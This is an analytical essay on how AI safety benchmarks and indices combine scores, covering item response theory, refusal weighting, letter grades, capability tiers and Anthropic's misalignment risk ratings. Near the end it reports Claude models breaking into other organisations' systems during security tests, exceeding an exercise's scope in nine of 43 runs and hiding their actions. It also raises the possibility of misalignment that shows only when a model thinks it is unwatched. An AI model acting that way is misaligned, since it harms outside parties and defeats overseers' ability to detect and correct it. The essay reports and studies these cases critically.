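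Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, got similar results on other benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, a ranking of unfamiliar models based on six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. The method can also separate models with nearly perfect scores. On a set of adversarial prompts collected by Anthropic, 67 of 77 models had safe rates above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, because the ability scale, like log-odds, stretches small differences between safe rates near 100%. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the method did worse than random selection. It still hadn't reached a correlation of 0.9 after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached it with about 556.

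Short tests are very useful because a developer can't run hundreds of thousands of prompts after every small change to a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only 75 prompts for three short tests covering the main differences they found, and a developer can run that many each time. If a new version does worse on one of those tests, the developer knows to investigate.

### How many factors there are

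Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether one underlying ability could explain the results on all eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations. They used the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance in ability between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

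They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65) but almost unrelated to truthfulness. The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker than the evidence against a single factor, since some of their statistical criteria supported two.

This partly supports summary scores, because two or three numbers capture most of the differences between 134 models on eight benchmarks. Publishing dozens of separate benchmark scores may therefore add less information than it seems to. But a single average of the eight is a poor summary. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89, so including both counts the same tendency twice. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so averaging the three cancels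 out part of what they measure.

The researchers show that reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores removes this cancellation. The average correlation among the three benchmarks rises from −0.18 to 0.78, and 25 adaptive prompts then recover the composite ranking almost perfectly. The reversed composite is a coherent measure of strictness, but it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so few users would want a developer to maximise it.

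A single benchmark may also contain several factors. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HarmBench results for 81 AI models in *HELM Safety*. HarmBench mixes direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them with statistical models. The best statistical model with a single ability assigned the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%, compared with about 77% for one with a separate ability for each type of request.

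Most of that gain seems to come from copyright, where failures depend largely on what a model memorised in training. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, using two abilities instead of one raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. The abilities for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, so averaging those two would put most models in roughly the right order, but including copyright makes the score harder to interpret. Ai2, an AI research institute, found a similar mixture in WildJailbreak, where results on harmful prompts mainly reflect safety but results on harmless ones are more closely associated with general reasoning.

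The estimates need some caution because, as Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. Human exams may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, while AI benchmarks have thousands of prompts and perhaps a hundred models, many of them closely related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the 25 AdvBench prompts that seemed most discriminating in one half of the models kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half without a statistical correction, and 68% with it.

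### Differences between models and one model's rare failures

Even a perfect common factor would only explain why some models are safer than others. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much harm it might do, which requires a different kind of measurement.

Researchers who build composite indices distinguish reflective from formative measurement. In a reflective measure, one underlying quantity causes all the results, as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer. The results should then be correlated, and removing one changes little. In a formative measure, the parts together make up the quantity, as rent, food and transport make up the cost of living. The parts needn't be correlated, and leaving one out changes what the total means. Item response theory assumes reflective measurement, but total harm is formative. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe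 a similar problem with a related statistical method, which they say shows "what varies most, not what matters most". Help with fraud and help with bioweapons harm different people, even if models that refuse one usually refuse the other, so high correlation isn't a good enough reason to drop either or reduce its weight.

A prompt that every model fails can't help rank the models, so item response studies remove it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 prompts that had no valid answers or gave the same result for every model. This is sensible for their purpose, but a prompt that gets working weapon instructions from every model may be the most important in the test.

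Failures that occur in only one model hardly affect the factors either. A prompt that only one of 192 models fails has a variance of about 0.005, compared with 0.25 for a prompt that half of them fail. A serious fault in a single model could easily be part of the 23% of variance that the three factors don't explain, or not show up in the variance at all.

Adaptive tests are especially likely to miss such a fault. For a very safe model they select difficult prompts, because easy ones seem to add little information. Suppose a model's ability is 2 and two prompts both have a discrimination of 1.5. A prompt with difficulty 2 provides about 100 times as much information as one with difficulty −2, which the model should pass 99.8% of the time. If a training error has made the model answer plain requests about nerve agents, which almost every other model refuses, those requests will have low difficulty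 ratings and the test will probably never include them. The model will receive a high score because it did well on the hard prompts.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide direct evidence that models with the same measured ability can fail on different prompts. They found 41 pairs of models that were indistinguishable on a 40-prompt test for each of the eight benchmarks, yet the two models in a pair got different results on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of this is noise, since a model accessed twice through the same service can give different answers. The typical disagreement from this source was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks where the researchers measured it. If the other six were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, noise would account for roughly 320 of the 1,052 differences, and the rest would be real differences between the models.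 The study collected only one response to each prompt, at temperature zero, so it can't measure failures that occur once in a thousand tries.

Item response theory includes a check for irregular models, called person-fit, which compares a model's responses with those expected at its estimated ability. It flags a model that fails easy prompts while passing hard ones. The researchers tested it by instructing models to be extremely cautious, but only in the category where each was weakest. This barely changed the models' estimated abilities, yet person-fit flagged 90% of the runs, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of normal models. A tail failure confined to one category might produce a similar pattern, though the researchers didn't test that. Person-fit needs the individual responses and a fairly long test. The researchers used 196 HarmBench prompts, and the check also worked with 100,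 but ten prompts spread over HarmBench's six categories other than copyright would leave fewer than two for each.

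## How published safety indices are calculated

Published safety indices differ in what they count as safety and in how they average the results. Some measure almost nothing except whether a model refuses harmful requests, others also penalise it for refusing harmless ones, and one grades companies on their policies and conduct. Anyone who knows an index's formula can calculate how bad a failure must be to noticeably change the overall score.

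### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The newest of these indices, which Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026, covers 56 models. Four of its five evaluations adapt public ones: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which tests whether a model still refuses when the user tries common jailbreaks.

The index combines two rates. The refusal rate, R, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the compliance rate, C, is the share of harmless requests that it answers. If the index used only R, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Scale Labs, which publishes the FORTRESS leaderboard, says that stronger safeguards can make a model refuse ordinary questions. It adds that benchmarks often test for this separately from jailbreaks, so a developer can improve one result at the expense of the other.

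Artificial Analysis describes its score as a "refusal-weighted mean", with more weight on refusals because the harms are so serious. As an ordinary weighted average, this would be

S = wR + (1 − w)C

with w above one half. The ranking can depend heavily on how far above one half w is. Suppose model J refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while model K refuses 92% and answers 90%. The weights in this table are illustrative, not the index's own.

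| Weight on refusals | J | K |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| 67% | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| 75% | 91.8 | 91.5 |
| 90% | 96.1 | 91.8 |

K answers eight times as many harmful requests as J but ranks higher unless refusals get at least about 74% of the weight. When refusals count twice as much as compliance, a model can offset each extra point of harmful requests it answers by answering two more points of harmless ones.

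The score also depends on which harms are tested. The index covers cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. This is a sensible place to start, since people will rarely dispute whether a model should have refused. But a model could deceive its users or leak their personal data without lowering its score.

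The index also leaves malicious use of tools for a later version. The launch article opens with recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently and caused harmful side effects, but an index of refusals can't measure such behaviour. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems during security tests were carrying out assigned tasks, so those incidents would not have affected their scores.

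A gap between the scores of a proprietary model and an open one may also come from filters rather than the models' training. *FORTRESS* (2025) explains that developers often add filters that screen requests and responses, and that some monitor their users' activity. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include such filters, but runs open-weight models locally without any. This is realistic, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filters can't use the index to tell how safe that setup is likely to be.

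### What a combined refusal score assumes

On a refusal test, a model can err by answering a harmful request (under-refusal) or refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that combining the two errors into one number builds in assumptions about how serious each one is and what share of requests are harmful (the base rate).

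A little algebra shows what a given weight implies. Let h be the share of real requests that are harmful, u the under-refusal rate and o the over-refusal rate. Let k be the number of needless refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. The average cost per request, counted in needless refusals, is

h × k × u + (1 − h) × o

The index takes away wu + (1 − w)o from a perfect score. The two expressions rank all models in the same order only if

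k = [w / (1 − w)] × [(1 − h) / h]

The middle column of the next table gives this k when refusals count twice as much as compliance. The last column gives the k above which J is the better choice.

| Share of requests that are harmful | k implied by a 2:1 weighting | J is better if k is above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 18 | 26 |
| 1% | 198 | 283 |
| 0.1% | 1,998 | 2,854 |

In a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, a 2:1 weighting makes one harmful answer count as much as about 2,000 needless refusals. That is probably too strict for a rude joke and far too lenient for working instructions for a nerve agent. No single weight can suit both, so the index works best when the harms it covers are about equally severe. The harms in the Artificial Analysis index are all serious, but helping with a biological weapon could lead to far more deaths than helping with self-harm.

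A pooled pass rate weights refusals by the share of harmful prompts in the benchmark. If 90% of the prompts are harmful, J scores 96.1% and K scores 91.8%. If 10% are harmful, J scores 72.9% and K scores 90.2%. As Reynolds writes, permissive models do better on a benchmark of mostly safe items, and cautious models do better when most items are unsafe.

Reynolds recommends reporting over-refusal and under-refusal separately. An organisation can still combine them for a particular use by choosing a base rate and how much harm to assign to each kind of error, but it then has to justify those choices. The paper's benchmark has only 18 items and tells us little about how models behave, but the argument about weights is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the benchmark.

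A buyer comparing dozens of models quickly may still find a single score with a fixed, published weighting more useful than two columns of percentages. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate separately, so a buyer who cares mostly about misuse can ignore the combined score.

### Formulas that penalise imbalance

Some designers use formulas that lower the score of a model with one weak result. HiveTrace publishes a leaderboard of guardrail classifiers. A guardrail can block safe content, which gives it a false positive rate (FPR), or miss harmful content, which gives it a false negative rate (FNR). For each dataset, HiveTrace takes the harmonic mean of the two success rates:

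S = 2(1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) / [(1 − FPR) + (1 − FNR)]

It then takes the harmonic mean of the scores within each group of datasets, such as the jailbreak datasets, and finally the geometric mean of the group scores.

A worked example suggests that easy datasets can hide a poor result in HiveTrace's scoring, even though HiveTrace writes that the weakest dataset "defines the group score" to prevent this. Suppose a guardrail blocks 2% of the safe content in one jailbreak dataset but misses 40% of the attacks. It scores 95% on two other jailbreak datasets and on three other groups.

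| Step | HiveTrace's formula | Ordinary averages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak dataset | 74.4% | 79.0% |
| Jailbreak group | 87.0% | 89.7% |
| Final score | 92.9% | 93.7% |

The guardrail misses two in five attacks on one dataset, which lowers its final score by about two points from the 95% it would otherwise have had. HiveTrace's formula gives a result less than one point below what ordinary averages would give. The weakest dataset determines the group score only when the score on that dataset is close to zero.

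HiveTrace specifies the final formula for groups with scores above zero. A group score of zero should make the whole geometric mean zero. If the calculation leaves that group out instead, a guardrail that fails the group completely could get a better total than one that barely passes it.

Another approach is to plot each model as a point, with one success rate on each axis, and measure its distance from the ideal point where both rates are 100%. With equal weights and a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

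S = 1 − √{[(1 − R)² + (1 − C)²] / 2}

Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than two small ones. The score equals 1 minus the power mean of the two error rates, with p = 2.

These formulas solve the problem of the model that refuses everything, but between J and K they favor the one that is less safe on harmful requests.

| Formula, with equal weights | Refuses everything | J | K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
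| Ordinary mean | 50.0 | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.0 | 82.0 | 91.0 |
| Distance from the ideal point | 29.3 | 78.8 | 90.9 |

K's lead over J grows from 6.5 points with the ordinary mean to about 9 with the harmonic mean and 12 with the distance formula. The last two formulas penalise J for its 70% compliance rate. They barely penalise K, because its 92% refusal rate is close to its 90% compliance rate, even though K answers one harmful request in 12. A penalty for imbalance depends on which percentage is lower, but severe failures are usually among the few errors on a test with a high percentage.

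HiveTrace keeps the two error rates visible by plotting them against each other for every guardrail. It also warns that it publishes no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so small differences in rank may mean nothing.

### HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and other plain averages

HELM Safety (2024) uses a simpler rule. Kaiyom and colleagues put the results of five benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1 and took the mean, so each benchmark has a weight of 20%. In the original announcement, the benchmarks ranged in size from the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests to the 58,492 questions of BBQ, a test of social bias. Pooling all the prompts instead would have given BBQ almost 60% of the weight and SimpleSafetyTests 0.1%.

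A later version of HELM Safety, 1.17.0, has results for 81 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's pages on *HarmBench*, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* list the number of prompts in four of the five HELM Safety benchmarks. If all five have equal weight, a single failure would lower a model's score by the following amounts.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Points lost per failure, out of 100 |
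|---|---:|---:|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.05 |
| XSTest | 450 | 0.04 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 995 | 0.02 |

A failure on SimpleSafetyTests lowers the score ten times as much as one on Anthropic Red Team because SimpleSafetyTests has fewer prompts, and the difference would shrink if someone added more. The extra weight happens to be reasonable, since SimpleSafetyTests consists of blunt requests about severe harms such as child sexual abuse and self-harm. But a model could answer ten of HarmBench's requests about chemical and biological weapons and lose only half a point.

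The lab also marks SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest and Anthropic Red Team as saturated, which generally means the leading models score close to the maximum. A saturated benchmark adds nearly the same amount to every leading model's total, so the remaining benchmarks largely decide the ranking, whatever the official weights are.

Harmless prompts have much less influence here than in the Artificial Analysis index. They appear mainly in XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. A model that refused every request would get full marks on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team, so it would score at least 60 out of 100 overall.

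A composite score also depends on which version of each test it includes. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench with plain requests and again with automatically generated jailbreaks, which lowered scores by an average of 26%. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 0.913 to 0.625, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.849 to 0.765. HarmBench makes up a fifth of the index, so using the jailbreak version would have lowered Claude 3 Haiku's index score by 5.8 points and GPT-4o mini's by 1.7. These models are old, but the choice between plain and adversarial prompts affects newer ones too.

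Missing grades can also raise a score. Kaiyom and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a grader, often refused to grade harmful text, and it graded only 72.8% of one weak model's HarmBench responses. Suppose half of a model's responses are harmful and the grader fails to grade 27.2% of all responses, all of them harmful. If the tester leaves out the ungraded responses, the measured failure rate falls from 50% to 31%. Kaiyom and colleagues avoided this by choosing two graders that rarely failed to return a grade.

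AIR-Bench 2024, which Stanford also runs, has 5,694 prompts. If every prompt counts equally, a model could answer 50 weapons requests in full and lose less than one point out of 100. Covering many categories helps testers find gaps in a model's safeguards, but it also reduces each category's effect on the average.

An index with fewer parts reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index combines six tests, and a lower score means a safer model. One of the tests measures whether a model refuses to answer dangerous questions about virology. A model with the worst possible result on that test and perfect results on the other five would score about 17 out of 100.

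EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index based partly on the requirements of the EU AI Act. It lists three component scores beside each total, so readers can see when one is low. The totals match the plain average of the components. GPT-5.5's components of 59, 100 and 68 average 76, which earns a B. Grok 4.1 Fast also gets a B, with components of 48, 87 and 64, although a total of 48 would earn a D.

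### The Future of Life Institute's grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies rather than individual models. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers and whether outside experts test its models. Seven independent experts then gave letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It published the domain grades alongside the overall score.

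| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F | D- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

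Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Its lowest grade was a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

An F in that domain would barely have changed Anthropic's result. A D+ is worth 1.3 points and each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, which would have fallen by about 0.22, to 2.44. The drop could have been slightly larger, because the letters in the table fit a rule in which each grade covers a range starting at its listed value. By that rule, a D+ runs from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so the overall score after an F would be between 2.38 and 2.44. A C+ runs from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so Anthropic would still have had a C+ and come first. It could have made up the loss by improving from C+ to A- in risk assessment.

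The index isn't entirely consistent in its grade cutoffs. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the table, which fits the rule, but a C+ in the text.

Letter grades also hide differences in score. An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, and each of the other grades spans 0.3 or 0.4 points. Alibaba Cloud's grades in the table are equal to or better than Z.ai's in every domain, yet Z.ai ranks higher by 0.01 points, so it must have scored higher in some domains where both companies received the same letter.

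Readers also can't see how much the experts disagree, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Three Bs and an F average 2.25, which is a C, and four grades close to C can produce the same average. Readers can't tell from the average whether an expert gave an F, let alone whether that expert may have noticed something serious that the others missed or may simply be a harsh grader.

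Expert grading has an advantage over a fixed formula. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so an expert could give a severe failure as much weight as it deserved. xAI received an F for current harms after reviewers pointed to reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of children. Reviewers also marked down companies with good benchmark results because of lawsuits over users' suicides. No published benchmark average would have reflected those cases.

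Test results make up only a small part of the index. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench are two of the nine indicators for current harms. If an expert weighted those nine equally, HELM Safety would determine about 2% of a company's overall score, and each of its five benchmarks about 0.4%. The institute treats benchmark results as a minimum and says they probably understate real harm. It also relies mostly on information that companies choose to publish, so it can't always tell a weak safety practice from one the company hasn't disclosed. A company can score well even if its model has a rare, severe failure, because the index mostly measures how companies behave.

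### When benchmarks disagree about the ranking

An average is easiest to defend when its parts rank models in roughly the same order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that many safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate strongly. The same may not be true of tests of AI agents, which can send emails, run code and spend money as well as write text.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour and ran 12 models on four of them. The four covered harmful tasks requested by the user, malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. To measure agreement, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank:

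W = 12Q / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of rankings and n is the number of models. Q is the sum, over all models, of the squared difference between a model's rank total and the average rank total.

They found a W of 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed less than expected by chance, but the difference is too small to suggest that they systematically oppose each other. For m = 4 rankings, the average correlation between pairs is (mW − 1) / (m − 1), or about −0.2.

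With only 12 models, the study could have missed weak agreement, though it would almost certainly have detected strong agreement. W would have had to reach about 0.45 (an average correlation of about 0.26) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Models with similar results can also swap ranks by chance, which lowers W even if the benchmarks measure related things.

Li and colleagues describe such results as contradictory safety conclusions, but they conflict only if each benchmark is supposed to measure agent safety as a whole. A model may reliably refuse to help a criminal and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page, because the two tasks require different skills. In that case, both rankings are right, and a buyer should use the one that fits the intended job. Resistance to hidden instructions matters most for an email assistant, because it reads messages from strangers.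 For a public chatbot without tools, users' own requests are the greater risk.

Averaging the four rankings would hide most of these differences. The ranks in a single ranking of 12 models have a standard deviation of about 3.5 places, but with a W of 0.10, the average ranks have a standard deviation of only about 1.1. The models would look much alike, and a model that came first on two benchmarks and last on the other two would land in the middle, next to one that came sixth or seventh on all four.

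Averaging the percentages instead of the ranks would create a different problem, because agent benchmarks measure different things. Li and colleagues cite early tests in which GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of harmful requests, GPT-4 followed hidden instructions in 24% to 47% of attacks, and even the safest agent in another benchmark misused its tools in 23.9% of ordinary tasks with room for error. Because these percentages have different denominators, their average would not be the probability of any one kind of failure. Li and colleagues kept the results of their four benchmarks separate, and Gray Swan's tracker also lists its results by benchmark.

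## Grades and risk tiers: what a threshold conceals

A level such as "Very Good" or "low" covers a range of results. Someone who sees only the level can't tell how close the model came to the next one, how uncertain the measurement was, or what evidence supports the rating. Even the best level can easily include a model with rare, severe failures.

### AILuminate's five grades

MLCommons designed AILuminate's overall grade for people without technical training who face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a system. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts. Ghosh and colleagues confirm that there are 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories, which range from defamation to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The overall grade depends on the share of all responses that break the benchmark's rules.

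Only the top grade has a fixed limit. The other four depend on how the model compares with a reference rate. The last column uses an invented reference rate of 2%.

| Grade | Share of violating responses | Violations in 12,000 if the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---:|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | 0–11 |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference | 12–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 121–359 |
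| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | 360–719 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 720 or more |

A model with 121 violations and one with 359 are both graded Good, although the second fails about three times as often. One more violation would move the second model to Fair.

The reference rate comes from the two best-scoring models with downloadable weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses the worse result of the two, which can make the standard much more lenient. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists a grade of Very Good for Google's Gemma 2 9b in the first results. Gemma meets the criteria for a reference model, so it must have been the better of the two, with at most half as many violations as the other. If Gemma had set the standard, a model that matched the actual reference would have received a Fair at best instead of a Good.

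A relative grade can change even when the model doesn't. A model with a 2.5% violation rate is graded Good when the reference rate is 2%, but Fair once the reference improves to 1.5%. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and want the standard to rise with it. A rising standard is reasonable for a buyer choosing among today's models, but it makes a Good from one year not comparable with a Good from another.

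### An Excellent model with a bad category

No system in the first round reached Excellent. A system with that grade could have up to 11 violations, all of them in the weapons category. Its violation rate there would be 1.1%, 11 times the overall limit of 0.1%.

The separate hazard grades guard against this, because they let a buyer see a weak category without the raw data. But these grades are also relative to a reference rate. The same 11 violations would earn a Very Good in weapons if the reference rate were 3%, a Good if it were 1%, a Fair if it were 0.5% and a Poor if it were 0.3%. The grade therefore depends as much on how well small open models handle weapons questions as on how well the tested model does.

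A model's overall grade can even differ from its grade in every hazard. Suppose one reference model has a violation rate of 1% in six hazards and 3% in the other six, and the second has the reverse. Both have an overall rate of 2%, but the worse result in each hazard is 3%. A model with a violation rate of 3.1% in every hazard would then get a Good in all 12 hazards but a Fair overall.

Like other pass-or-fail results, both kinds of grade do not reflect severity, so weapon instructions count no more than financial, medical, legal or voting advice without a disclaimer. The benchmark also records each violation under the category of the prompt, so if a model answered a question about defamation by helping with a crime, the violation would lower the defamation grade.

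Chance affects grades most near a cut-off. Even if the graders made no errors, a model with a true violation rate of 0.08%, which should get an Excellent, would miss the grade in about 26% of tests because it had 12 or more violations. A model with a true rate of 0.12% shouldn't get an Excellent, but it would in about 23% of tests because it had 11 or fewer. Ghosh and colleagues themselves list having too few prompts to detect rare critical events among the ways a benchmark can become unreliable.

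The grades also apply only to fairly unsophisticated users. The prompts imitate people who ask directly and people who know a few common tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker would get unsafe responses substantially more often. In a preliminary study for the benchmark, a method that adapts its prompts to the model raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

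### Tiers for dangerous capabilities

The companies that build the most capable models use named levels, called capability tiers, for a different purpose. Each tier describes what a model could help someone do when performing at its best, and reaching a tier commits the developer to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons for people who have only basic technical training. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed Anthropic's evidence, describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" capability could create new ones. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model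 could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

All three companies assess each domain separately. A model that reaches the threshold for biological weapons needs the corresponding safeguards even if it is far below the threshold for cyberattacks. This is a major advantage over a composite score such as a weighted average, in which a good result in one domain can offset a bad one in another.

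Within a domain, though, the company still combines several kinds of evidence into one verdict, largely by judgement. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. According to MCNAIR, that conclusion depends mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas and gave poorly calibrated technical advice. These exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

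Three careful experts can learn a great deal about how a model reasons, but they can test only a few projects. Suppose the model could give decisive help with one in five of the projects a weapons team might attempt. If each expert tried one project at random, all three would miss the problem about half the time. A rating of "below CB-2" doesn't show whether three experts or 300 tested the model.

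A tier also doesn't show whether the safeguards that go with it were switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an 11-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. The lapse changed the risk but not the model's tier.

A tier also changes meaning when the company redefines it. Anthropic updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research in the same report. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the new weapons threshold covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. A model that helped in some other way might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

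### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic also rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment. The rating was "very low" in February 2026. In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept that rating but said the risk was higher than before. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they did. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

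In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the August change to "increased uncertainty" after companies and testers disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than to a higher estimate of the risk. The August report adds that its arguments probably still support "very low". By its own account, then, Anthropic may have changed the label without changing its estimate, although it kept the same label when its estimate rose. Because one label covers both the estimate and Anthropic's confidence in it, readers can't tell which has changed.

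Anthropic reached its verdict through eight claims. As thezvi explains, the underlying model divides the risk into three types of misalignment and multiplies three quantities for each:

risk = P₁H₁U₁ + P₂H₂U₂ + P₃H₃U₃

The first type is misalignment Anthropic already knows about. The second is unknown and pervasive, meaning it would show up across a broad range of situations. The third is unknown and context-dependent, meaning it appears only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each type, P is the probability that it exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

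The third type is a tail failure, and the case for it is the weakest. Anthropic claims that its expected harm is low, but with less confidence than it has in its claim about pervasive misalignment. thezvi thinks the supporting argument is little more than past experience with Anthropic's models. thezvi also objects that the relevant context might be the model's belief that nobody is testing it, in which case more testing of the same kind wouldn't help. The grade "low" hides these weaknesses because it covers the best-supported and worst-supported terms of the sum together.

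The claims are also worded loosely enough that readers can infer very different risks from them. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. If one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 75%, the chance that such misalignment exists and safeguards fail is 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.25%. If another takes them to mean 10% and 55%, the chance is 0.10 × 0.45, or 4.5%, which is 18 times as high.

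The claims also depend on one another. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to reason or act without leaving visible signs, and Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if it were false. A shared weakness can make safeguards much more likely to fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can evade all three in the same way, the probability that they all fail rises to about 5.1%.

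thezvi has a simpler objection to "very low". One of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone secretly tampering with the training data, is "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if this risk belongs in the total, the total can't be "very low". thezvi agrees with the final rating, though, because of the uncertainty in the model as a whole.

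The incidents show how much a "low" rating can include. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of them, in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

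A 21% failure rate is compatible with a "low" rating, because the rating refers only to catastrophic harm and the test conditions were unusual. But the case gives reason to doubt the claim that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. As thezvi points out, the company learned only from a retrospective review that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during its security tests. It began that review after similar events at OpenAI, and found that models had had unintended internet access 141,006 times.

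### Agreeing with a verdict for different reasons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, has reviewed several of Anthropic's judgments about risk levels. It has often accepted the level Anthropic assigned but rejected part of the argument for it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and relied partly on the model already having been used for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had also called the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research very low. In a later review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim.

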